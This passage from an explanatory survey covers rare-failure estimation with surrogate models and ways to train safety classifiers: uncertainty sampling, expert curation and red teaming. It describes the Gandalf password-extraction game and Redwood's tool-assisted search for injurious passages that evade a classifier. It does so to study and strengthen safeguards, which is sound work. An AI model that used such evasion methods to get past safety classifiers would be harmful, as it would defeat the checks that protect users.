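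The overall ranking calls for some caution because the researchers measured accuracy on a random population of 10 million cases, which has its own sampling error. On one four-branch version this error is about 0.67%, more than three times the 0.2% accuracy target, so reaching the target was partly luck. The same problem affects every test except the oscillator. U's weakness on the four-branch function is probably still real, because U often took nearly twice as many runs as other rules to reach a comparable error. A possible reason, illustrated by Candidate C, is that a rule that keeps resolving uncertain cases near a known stretch of boundary is slow to find other stretches.

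Moran and Morato's remedy is to make the trade-off explicit. They score each candidate on closeness to the threshold (exploitation) and on standard deviation (exploration). After discarding any candidate that another beats on both scores, they choose among the rest with a weight that shifts gradually from exploration to exploitation. This method came second overall, behind a "portfolio" method that switches between existing rules. But on a further test with 40 inputs, it came ninth, and the best rule was to explore for as long as the estimate of p keeps changing. An engineer who doesn't know the shape of the failure domain therefore can't safely prefer one rule in every case.

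### How many runs a surrogate saves

The oscillator gives the cleanest comparison with plain Monte Carlo, which simulates random cases and counts failures. At p = 0.0048, plain Monte Carlo needs about 21,000 runs for a relative standard error of 10%, 150 times the median of 139 runs with U.

The surrogate saves more simulations as failures become rarer. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) tested failure probabilities down to 1 in 100,000. The last column below shows how many cases the surrogate classified. Plain Monte Carlo would need that many simulations to get the same sampling error.

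| Test | Source | Inputs | p | Simulation runs | Cases classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch function | Wang and colleagues | 2 | 0.0023 | 62 | 100,000 |
| Clamped beam | Wang and colleagues | 6 | 0.0034 | 164 | 100,000 |
| Plateau function | Booth and Renganathan | 4 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 3.5 million |
| Aircraft wing section | Booth and Renganathan | 7 | about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | 2.5 million |
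| Ishigami function | Booth and Renganathan | 3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 | 15 million |
| Herbie function | Booth and Renganathan | 2 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 | 35 million |
| Hartmann function | Booth and Renganathan | 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 | 100 million |

The wing section is the most realistic of these. Each simulation of the airflow takes nearly half an hour, so 500 runs take about ten days on one computer and 2.5 million would take about 140 years. Booth and Renganathan did not know the true value of p, so they checked their estimate by repeating the whole procedure from a new starting design. The two estimates, 0.000337 and 0.000343, differ by less than 2%.

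Plain Monte Carlo is a weak baseline, though. On the Hartmann function, subset simulation with 1,000 cases per level would take about 4,600 runs, roughly eight times as many as the surrogate needs, although the subset simulation estimate would be rougher.

A surrogate can also estimate p accurately while making errors that would matter more in a classifier, because false alarms and missed failures offset each other in the estimate. On the four-branch function, the surrogate that Wang and colleagues built gave p = 0.00231, about 1% below the 0.00234 from simulating all 100,000 cases, yet it misclassified 19 cases. The paper lists 11 false alarms and 8 missed failures, but those counts would put the surrogate's estimate above the simulated one, so they are probably reversed. If so, the surrogate missed 11 of the 234 failures, or almost 5%.

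When p is very small, estimating it takes so many predictions that even a surrogate can be slow. In the wing example, Booth and Renganathan needed just over ten minutes on ten processors to predict a million scores. Estimating p = 1/1,000,000 to within 10% takes 100 million predictions, or about 17 hours at that speed. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 combinations of surrogate, selection rule, stopping rule and estimation method on 20 problems, and concluded that surrogates work best with estimation methods more sophisticated than plain random sampling. Subset simulation is one such method, and its thousands of evaluations take little time when a surrogate supplies the scores.

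### Dividing the budget between learning and estimating

AK-MCS uses every run to improve the surrogate. Booth and Renganathan argue that this eventually brings little benefit. On the Herbie function, which has four separate failure regions, their estimate of p had levelled off after 100 of the 150 runs. They therefore divide the runs into two stages. Stage 1 searches for the boundary across the whole input space, including places where real cases rarely occur, because runs there help to constrain the surrogate. Stage 2 uses the remaining runs on the members of the random population whose classification is most uncertain. The final estimate uses the true result for every member simulated in stage 2 and the surrogate's prediction for the rest.

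They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(x) = -\pi\log\pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi),$$

where π is the surrogate's probability that x fails. Entropy peaks at π = 0.5 and falls evenly on both sides, so it ranks candidates in exactly the same order as U. In effect, stage 2 applies the AK-MCS rule in a single batch, after a different rule has found the boundary. The two-stage design beat an all-boundary search on three of the four test functions and roughly tied on the Herbie function.

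The second stage works only because running a case once settles its result. Booth and Renganathan note that the advantage disappears when repeated runs of the same case can give different results, as can happen with human labels when experts disagree.

They also tested importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on language models. In the surrogate version, the engineer uses some runs to train a surrogate and the rest to test new cases, mainly where the surrogate predicts failure. With a few hundred runs, the estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

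In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) revise their 2025 method. They object to its separate budgets for training and estimation because runs that train the surrogate contribute nothing to the estimate. In the new version, every run is used for both. Each round draws five new cases, mostly from regions where the surrogate predicts failure and otherwise from the original input distribution. On a version of the Herbie function with a failure probability of about 1 in 11,000, the estimate settled after roughly 200 runs. In one example, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. They did not compare the new version with the 2025 one, so it is unclear which makes better use of a budget.

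Renganathan and Booth also prove that their method will eventually sample everywhere, so it can't miss a failure region forever. This guarantee offers little protection at realistic budgets. With their settings, at most 30% of the runs, or about 150 out of 500, come from the original distribution. If an isolated region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that any of those draws lands in it is at most about 1.5%. In practice, the method relies on the surrogate's uncertainty to lead it to such regions.

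Another approach divides the work between a global surrogate and a local one. In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) fit a polynomial to the whole input space, mark a buffer zone where its predictions are close to the threshold, and fit a second polynomial to new runs inside that zone. They tested this on a model of the hot gas around a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. With p set at 0.001, the global polynomial overestimated p by 49.5% after 70 runs. Another 56 runs in the buffer zone cut the error to below 1%.

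If the zone is too narrow, part of the true boundary can lie outside it, and later runs never correct the error there. In a one-input example, the method reduced the error only from 6.8% to 1.6%, and doubling the width of the zone removed the remaining error. The current version also assumes a single zone, so it isn't suited to problems with several separate failure regions.

The Titan test also qualifies Walter's warning that the second stage will probably fail if the first design contains no failures. None of the 70 initial runs had failed, but the score varied smoothly enough for the polynomial to extrapolate to roughly the right place. But when Booth and Renganathan chose the first design at random from the population, the initial surrogates were very poor, and later runs could not correct them. Their successful designs began with 20 to 100 points spread over the whole input range, which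 is practical with seven inputs or fewer.

### When to stop

The AK-MCS rule, which requires every U to exceed 2, can stop the search too late, because a single doubtful case keeps it going even if that case would change the estimate of p by one part in a thousand. It can also stop too early, because the 2.3% risk of misclassifying a case with a U of 2 adds up over many cases. At p = 1/10,000, a population of a million contains about 100 failures. If 1% of its members had a U of 2, the engineer should expect about 230 of them to be misclassified, more than twice the number of true failures.

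Many engineers therefore watch the estimate of p instead. Wang and colleagues stop when two consecutive estimates differ by less than a chosen amount. But an estimate can also be stable because the surrogate has found no failures. In the 40-input test by Moran and Morato, all 11 rules had a relative error of about 100% for the first 75 rounds, which means the surrogates predicted almost no failures. An engineer who stopped when the estimate settled could have reported a failure probability of zero, when the true value was about 1 in 500.

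Booth and Renganathan guard against this by requiring a minimum number of observed failures, normally ten, before stage 1 can end. After that, they check the estimate every ten runs and stop once two changes in a row are smaller than the population's own sampling error,

$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/M},$$

where M is the population size. Smaller changes would be lost in the sampling noise anyway. On the wing section, where they required 40 failures, stage 1 ended after 180 runs in one repetition and 160 in the other. But ten failures from one region would satisfy the rule just as well as ten from four regions.

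All of these rules rely on the surrogate to some degree, and conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, could test how reliable it is. The engineer would simulate some extra random cases and measure how many standard deviations separate each true score from its prediction. These measurements would give a multiple that fits the surrogate's actual errors, which would replace the 2 in the AK-MCS rule. The resulting intervals would contain the true score for a guaranteed share of new random cases, even if the surrogate's errors weren't normally distributed.

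This guarantee has two drawbacks for rare failures. First, the extra cases must be random draws from the population, because cases chosen for their low U don't represent it. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 of these draws. Second, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so at p = 1/10,000 the intervals could contain the true score for 95% of the population and still miss it for every failure.

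### What the surrogate assumes

The standard Gaussian process assumes that the score varies smoothly and, along each input dimension, at about the same rate everywhere. The Plateau function violates the second assumption because it has flat areas separated by a steep drop. For that test and the wing section, Booth and Renganathan used a deep Gaussian process, which first stretches or compresses the input space so that the score varies more evenly across it. The polynomials that Gaymann and colleagues fit also require a smooth score near the boundary.

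The method also needs its inputs to form a fairly short list of numbers, and the distance between two lists has to help predict the difference in score. Most of the tests had between two and eight inputs. The surrogates had trouble with the 40-input problem, even though it was unusually simple, with a score that depends only on the sum of the inputs. Moran and Morato found that when runs cluster near one part of the boundary, the software can fit length scales that are too short. Predictions then get worse in thinly sampled areas, and for some rules the error in p rose again after it had fallen.

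## The case for labelling what the classifier is least sure of

A developer can choose the next texts to label much as an engineer chooses the next simulation to run. The developer trains a classifier on the existing labels, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled texts, and sends the least certain cases to a labeller. The developer then adds the new labels to the training set, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process. This is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale introduced for text in 1994. With two classes, the least certain cases are those with a predicted probability of harm closest to 0.5. They correspond to the cases with a low U in AK-MCS.

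Supporters of labelling the least certain cases argue that a classifier learns little from a label on a case it already gets right. In an idealised example, a million texts are sorted from least to most harmful, with a single point where safe turns to unsafe. Labelling the middle text shows which half contains that point, and repeating this about 20 times finds it exactly. In the running example, random labelling takes 10,000 labels on average to find one unsafe text. But the halving search works only if the texts are already in the right order, and a partly trained classifier can sort them only roughly.

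### OpenAI's moderation system

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI used uncertainty sampling to build an early moderation classifier. The classifier covered eight categories of unwanted text, some of them very rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

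In each round, the team drew a large random sample of text from OpenAI's products, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest classifier. Three pipelines then selected texts in parallel for labelling. One chose at random, so that part of the training data resembled ordinary traffic. Another chose at random among texts that scored above a threshold in some category and so were likely failures. The third took the texts with scores closest to 0.5. The team then reweighted the combined selection so that large groups of texts with the same metadata didn't crowd out small ones.

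To test the system, the team trained two classifiers from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. Each went through three rounds, in which the team scored 500,000 production texts and labelled about 2,000. The three pipelines chose the texts to label for one classifier, and random sampling alone chose them for the other. The last two columns of the table below convert the published percentages into labels per failure.

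| Category | Share of random labels | Share of pipeline labels | Random labels per failure | Pipeline labels per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67 | 4 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 182 | 16 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 208 | 10 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 400 | 23 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 417 | 41 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 588 | 32 |
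| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1,111 | 54 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3,333 | 149 |

The pipelines raised the yield by 10 to 22 times, and the resulting classifier improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues report that for rare categories, the area under the precision-recall curve grew up to tenfold. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches more harmful texts and flags fewer safe ones.

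Most of the failures in the pool still went unlabelled. At a rate of 0.03%, a pool of 500,000 texts would contain about 150 examples of threatening hate, and 2,000 labels at 0.67% would include about 13 of them. This estimate is rough because the 0.03% probably comes from only two texts among some 6,000 random labels. The 0.017% rate in user prompts would put about 85 examples in the pool, so the pipelines would have picked nearly one in six. In any case, 2,000 labels could not have covered every failure, since about 17,000 texts in the pool would have broken at least one rule.

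The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from uncertainty sampling. Markov and colleagues report only the combined yield of the three pipelines. The high-score pipeline was designed to find likely failures, so it may well have produced most of that yield.

### Starting without examples of failure

Uncertainty sampling is only useful once a classifier has been trained on some examples of failure. This is known as the cold-start problem. OpenAI's team struggled to find public datasets for self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples. One template was for a forum post in which a teenage girl describes a friend's self-harm. GPT-3 had to include a given word, avoid the phrase "self-harm" and make some spelling mistakes. The team varied these details at random to get more diverse texts.

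The team could start the process with synthetic text but still needed real examples. A hate classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 on production text, again measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.843. Mixing in much more synthetic text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

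Developers can also find their first examples by searching. In *Agile Modeling*, a Google project on images, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) asked users to describe a concept, such as "gourmet tuna", in words. A model that represents text and images in the same way retrieved the pictures closest to the description, and the user labelled 100 of them in under three minutes. Uncertainty sampling then chose more pictures from a pool of 10 million.

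*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar process to sort attacks on language models into categories. Its 279,000 prompts came from a game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. For each category, the labeller repeatedly judged the prompt closest to the classifier's current boundary, and 100 to 200 labels were enough. The first examples came from random draws or, for rare categories, from a search for prompts with similar embeddings.

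A search finds only the kinds of failure that the searcher describes. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether uncertainty sampling can make up for this. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. All 50 hateful comments in the starting set were about Muslims. After 1,000 further labels, the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling caught 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% for one trained on randomly chosen comments. This is probably because the first classifier confidently judged hate speech against other religions safe, giving it scores far from 0.5.

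The starting set was only part of the problem, because uncertainty sampling did worse than random labelling even when the set included every religion. In the Muslim-only test, uncertainty sampling found 69 hateful comments, when random labelling would be expected to find about 12, but the resulting classifier caught a smaller share of hate speech than the one trained with random labelling, even against Muslims. Finding more failures per label therefore doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Some of the difference may come from the threshold, since Silcock and Löwe counted only the comments that each classifier flagged at its default threshold.

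Uncertainty sampling did much better on an easier task. Silcock and Löwe also trained classifiers to find world and sports news, which together made up 1% of a set of articles. The starting set had no sports articles, but the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling still caught 90% of sports articles, compared with 56% for random labelling.

### Why 0.5 can be the wrong place to look

A starting set with equal numbers of safe and harmful texts gives the classifier a false idea of how common harm is. Let L(x) be the number of times likelier a text x is among failures than among safe texts. If the classifier's scores are accurate for the balanced set, a score of 0.5 means that L(x) = 1. In the pool, where failures have probability p, the odds that x is a failure are

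$$\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = L(x)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At p = 1/10,000, a text that scores 0.5 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a failure, the same as a text drawn at random. For an even chance, L(x) must be 9,999, which corresponds to a score of 0.9999. Adding labels from the pool, most of them safe, gradually corrects the classifier's scores, but the developer finds few failures among the first texts labelled.

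*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) started from a dataset with too many positive examples. Almost all the cases that the first model scored near 0.5 were negative, and only later rounds corrected this.

Their main experiment is the strongest evidence for uncertainty sampling when positives are extremely rare. They looked for duplicate questions in a pool of 38 billion pairs from Quora, of which about 1 in 300,000 were duplicates. Scoring every pair would have taken too long, so they computed an embedding for each question, found its 1,000 nearest neighbours, and chose the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. With a budget of 232,100 labels, random sampling found one duplicate and uncertainty sampling found 87,594, or one for every 2.6 labels.

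The experiment also showed the value of negatives that resemble positives. Labelling the pairs most likely to be duplicates found more duplicates (103,181) than uncertainty sampling, but produced an almost identical classifier. On a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, uncertainty sampling again found slightly fewer positives but produced a better classifier, with an average precision of 20.1% against 15.1%. In a further test on Quora, a classifier trained on every duplicate in the pool plus an equal number of random negatives reached an average precision of 22.2%, compared with 32.5% for uncertainty sampling.

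These experiments simulated labelling with existing datasets, so nobody had to judge the chosen pairs afresh. Duplicate questions also resemble each other by definition, which makes them easy to find by comparing embeddings. A harmful reply isn't defined by its resemblance to another text, though a developer could search for texts similar to known failures.

Other researchers have tried to correct the choice of 0.5 directly. *GALAXY* (Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) sorts the pool by score and picks two labelled examples of opposite classes. It labels the example halfway between them and keeps halving the gap until two neighbours have different labels. It then labels more examples around that point, whatever the score there.

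When a ranking is imperfect, neighbouring examples have different labels in many places, and every labelling mistake can create another such place. *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with DIRECT, a method that looks for the single threshold that would misclassify the fewest examples. In each round, half the labels go to narrowing down that threshold and half to the examples closest to it. On one set of images, DIRECT needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling. In another test, with 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong, existing methods did worse than random sampling, but DIRECT still saved more than 60% of the labels.

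These gains have not carried over to text. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on five imbalanced text datasets, with labelling budgets of 10% and 20% of the pool. Plain uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy on new texts than random labelling in nine of the ten comparisons. GALAXY beat plain uncertainty sampling in four, and DIRECT did worse than random labelling in eight. The paper's own method, which also uses predictions from a large pretrained model, beat plain uncertainty sampling in only five. Those predictions were poor here, with accuracies of 7% to 54% on their own. The budgets were also large for safety work, where 10% of a pool of 500,000 would be 50,000 labels.

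### Google's pairs of opposites

A language model can now provide the first labels itself, given only a description of the policy. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google used this to train classifiers for unsafe advertisements:

1. A prompted model labels a large pool of ads, for example as clickbait or benign.
2. Software clusters the ads in each class separately.
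3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels.
4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the pool take priority.
5. Half or more of the expert labels go towards fine-tuning the model and the rest towards evaluating it. The process then repeats with the improved model.

The pairs resemble Walter's ideal first design, with points on both sides of the boundary, but here the boundary is the prompted model's. If that model labels a whole type of clickbait as benign, and none of those ads resemble anything it labels as clickbait, the experts never see those ads.

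Google compared this process with ordinary fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, using two tasks and two sizes of its Gemini Nano model. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

where a is the share of cases on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is useful when one class dominates. Two raters who each marked a random 5% of ads as unsafe would agree 90.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

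| Task | Model size (parameters) | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with curated expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The curated training sets had only about 400 examples for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one. The larger model agreed with experts much more closely after training on them. The smaller model did about as well as it had with the larger dataset, which could count as a saving in labels. But its kappa on the harder task was 0.13, only slightly better than chance, so it learned little about that task from either dataset.

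The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In the experiments above, the training sets became 250 to 400 times smaller. Human effort fell by less, because the evaluation sets also needed expert labels and the experts worked in pairs. If two experts judged every example, the simpler task took about 1,300 expert judgements, 77 times fewer than the crowd's 100,000. Each expert judgement also costs more than a crowd worker's.

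It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ads, because two other things also changed. The labels came from experts instead of a crowd whose kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of unsafe ads also rose from about 5% to about 40%. Separating these effects would take at least one more comparison, with experts labelling a random or class-balanced set of the same size.

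The evaluation also favoured the curated models. Krause and Chang tested both kinds of model on ads chosen by the curation process, so the crowd-trained models were tested on difficult cases of an unfamiliar kind. The split between training and evaluation was random, so one ad of a near-identical pair could end up in training and the other in the test. The curated models agreed better with experts on confusing ads, but the results don't show how either kind of model would do on ordinary ones.

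In *Enhancing User Safety*, another Google team (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) looked for ads similar to known failures. They wanted to catch ads that are offensive only in response to a particular search, such as a "night out dress" advertised to someone shopping for an eight-year-old's graduation. They built a network linking ads with similar images and landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours. This produced borderline pairs of searches and ads, and people labelled several thousand of them. A large model trained on these labels then labelled billions of examples, including millions of borderline ones, to train a small, fast model.

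In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous system, without increasing false alarms. Earlier filters remove the obvious cases, and the small model blocks about 1 in 10,000 of the ads that remain. The improvement came from the whole system, including the larger model and its billions of machine-made labels, so it is unknown how much the search for borderline cases contributed.

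### Recent guardrail classifiers

Developers of guardrails, another name for safety classifiers, use the same approach. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a group of classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts, and ran them on the rest. People then labelled prompts whose predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Of the selected prompts, 70.1% were adversarial, meaning they disguised what the user wanted.

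The final set had only 1,275 prompts, but the best classifier trained on it had the highest average score across five safety benchmarks of all the systems tested. The set also differed from ordinary training data in that annotators wrote a sentence describing what each user was trying to do. The experiments mainly tested how best to use those descriptions, and they don't show how well a classifier would have done if trained on 1,275 randomly chosen prompts with the same descriptions.

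Uncertain prompts were also hard for people to judge. Agreement between annotators who labelled the same prompts had a kappa of 0.55, well below the 0.8 that Krause and Chang found necessary to reliably beat crowdsourced data. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of prompts. A developer who selects uncertain cases may therefore be selecting those where a single label is least trustworthy.

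*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a small language model to pick hard examples for fine-tuning a larger guardrail, which saves computing time.

Careful selection helps less when the pool has already been filtered. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a Llama model first filtered the comments for relevance. Two common selection methods, BADGE (which combines uncertainty with variety) and Core-Set (which aims only for variety), then did worse than random sampling. For three of the four models trained in the study, labels from a language model also produced better classifiers than human labels did, at a tenth of the cost. If machine labels are that good, a developer may gain more from labelling more texts than from choosing them more carefully.

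### Only failures already in the pool

A selection method can only find failures that are in the pool. At a failure rate of p = 1/10,000, a pool of 500,000 outputs contains about 50 failures. At 1 in a million, there is a 61% chance that it contains none. Collecting 100 failures at that lower rate would take about 100 million outputs, all of which the developer would have to generate and score.

The limit matters less once a model is in wide use, because daily traffic adds failures to the pool without extra effort from the developer. Before release, the developer has to pay for every output in it.

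Writing variations on the cases in a small pool produces more training examples. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, divided about 11,000 Reddit posts into clusters and had a person label the most uncertain posts in each. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variations of every labelled post. The best classifier trained on the results had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.5, compared with 66.0 when the posts were chosen at random. For emergencies, the rarest category, the method produced 30 examples, compared with 12 for random selection. Because these totals count each post along with its five variations, they represent only five real emergencies and two, respectively.

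Writing a variation is like making a move in splitting, but without checking whether the new text scores higher than the old one. Because splitting makes that check at every step, it can start from an ordinary case and produce failures that no existing pool contains. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, Walter's exact walk would take about 276 scored cases per failure, or about 28,000 for 100 failures, compared with about 100 million by random sampling. However, the walk needs a score that rises smoothly towards failure and a way to make small random changes to a text.

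## The case for searching for failures by red teaming

People can also produce failures that no pool contains, and they don't need a smooth score to guide them. Someone who wants an example of hate speech can look for one with a search engine or write one. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that cause failures, relies on this ability. Its supporters argue that when failures are rare, a developer should pay people to look for them rather than to label outputs chosen at random or by a classifier.

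### Search against labelling

Attenberg and Provost made this argument in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), while working for AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid objectionable web pages. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million pages were objectionable, depending on the category. The better-known version of the paper is *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

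One study compared uncertainty sampling with "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each class. It simulated the searches by drawing equal numbers of known positives and known negatives at random. On six collections of text, with 20 to 200 negatives for every positive, guided learning generally improved the classifier much faster. When the study reduced the positives in one collection to 1 in 10,000, neither uncertainty sampling nor random sampling could reliably find a single positive in 10,000 draws.

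Uncertainty sampling also stalled on an easier collection, where about 1 article in 80 was positive. Attenberg and Provost tracked the unlabelled positives and found groups of them among articles the classifier confidently rated negative. Uncertainty sampling reached those groups only after it had used up the articles the classifier was less sure about. The main argument for searching is that a method that selects uncertain cases will pass over those where the classifier is confidently wrong.

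Starting from one known failure can save thousands of labels. Suppose, in a variation on the earlier halving example, that 100 failures sit next to each other somewhere in the middle of a line of a million texts. Random labelling would take 10,000 labels on average to find one, but once someone supplies a failure, halving the gap on each side finds both ends of the group in about 40 labels. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows that, on some problems, algorithms that can ask a person either to label a case or to search for one the current classifier gets wrong improve exponentially on those that can only ask for labels. But if the failures form ten separate groups, someone has to find an example from each.

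Whether searching is worthwhile depends on how much it costs compared with labelling. In one of Attenberg and Provost's simulations, searching and uncertainty sampling were equally good value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, they could buy several hundred objectionable pages for about twice the price of labelling the same number. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, paid crowdworkers $0.15 to find a news headline on a given topic and assumed a price of $0.03 per label. At those prices, searching costs less per positive than random labelling whenever positives make up less than 20% of the pool. If 2% are positive, random labelling costs $1.50 per positive, ten times as much as searching, and if 1 in 10,000 are positive, it costs $300. But headlines are easy to find, and an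 expert looking for a new way to get weapons advice out of a model would charge far more.

The cheaper option can change during a project, because a better classifier picks out more positives from the pool. Lin and colleagues therefore kept estimating the cost of a positive from each source and bought the next batch from whichever looked cheapest, with some allowance for sources they had rarely tried. Over a range of budgets, this gave better classifiers on average than Attenberg and Provost's rule of searching first and switching once to uncertainty sampling. The main weakness of Lin and colleagues' method is that it treats all positives as equally useful.

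Software can do some of the searching. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*, wanted examples of uncommon meanings of words, such as "bass" for the fish. Their method computes the embedding of one example sentence from a dictionary, then draws unlabelled sentences with probability

$$q_i \propto e^{-d_i/\lambda},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between sentence i and the example, and λ controls how widely the search spreads. Once it finds a sentence with the right meaning, it switches to uncertainty sampling.

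Because each sentence's chance of selection is known, the method can also estimate how common the meaning is and stop searching if the meaning is almost certainly too rare to matter. A safety team would have to set that cut-off very low. The estimate is least reliable when some cases lie far from the example, because those cases are unlikely to be drawn but get a large weight when they are.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

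A developer who already has a classifier needs to find the failures it misses, which are rarer than failures in general. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. If 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech, a reviewer reading random pages would have to check about 20,000 to find one that the classifier missed, and would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

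Researchers turned the search for classifier errors into a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Players submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong and earned up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so a hateful page that it rated as certainly harmless paid the most.

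The team needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, players had to wait for a person to check each page, which could take hours, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The team then showed them the classifier's output immediately. Players began submitting harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classification was wrong. The team then set separate tasks for misses and false alarms.

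In the final version, 27% of submissions to the hate speech game were real errors, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's scores. For adult content, the shares were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had rated an objectionable page harmless with 100% confidence, so uncertainty sampling would have chosen those pages last.

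To check whether the errors the players found were oddities, the team trained a new model on them to tell misses from false alarms. It did well on players' finds it had not seen, which suggests that the classifier had systematic blind spots. But it did poorly on errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the players' finds. The two methods uncovered different problems, so neither could replace the other. The team did not test whether training on the players' finds would improve the original classifier.

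### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a test of this kind in 2022, reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues). The team chose a deliberately simple safety requirement. A language model added one sentence to a short passage of fan fiction, and that sentence was not allowed to describe an injury to any character. A classifier scored each continuation and rejected any above a threshold. According to Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury.

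The first classifier learned from 166,210 passages, 10% of which contained an injury. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results.

| Round | How the team produced examples | Training examples | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote injurious passages that scored below 0.05 | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | GPT-3 reworded the manual finds, and software kept versions that the classifier passed | 12,514 | 21% |
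| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited passages with suggestions from software | 4,904 | 62% |

The low share of injuries among the paraphrases probably comes from the filter, which kept only the versions that the classifier passed. A paraphrase can easily pass if it no longer contains an injury.

The tool in the third round highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. As in splitting, small changes gradually move a score in the desired direction. But Walter's walk climbs towards failure, while the contractors lowered the classifier's score and checked that the passage still described an injury, a check that required human judgement.

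Training on the misses already found made new ones harder to find. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a miss by the first classifier and 26 minutes to find one by the last. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Ordinary performance hardly changed. Human raters preferred the filtered story to an unfiltered one 49.3% of the time before this training and 49.4% afterwards, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages both before and after.

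However, the project didn't show that the classifier had become more reliable on ordinary text. Among 100,033 random passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of those. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate. Redwood Research concluded that the training had neither reduced the failure rate on random passages nor eliminated the most blatant failures, although poor choices in the training process might explain this. It also added a note to its original announcement that called the tone "overly positive".

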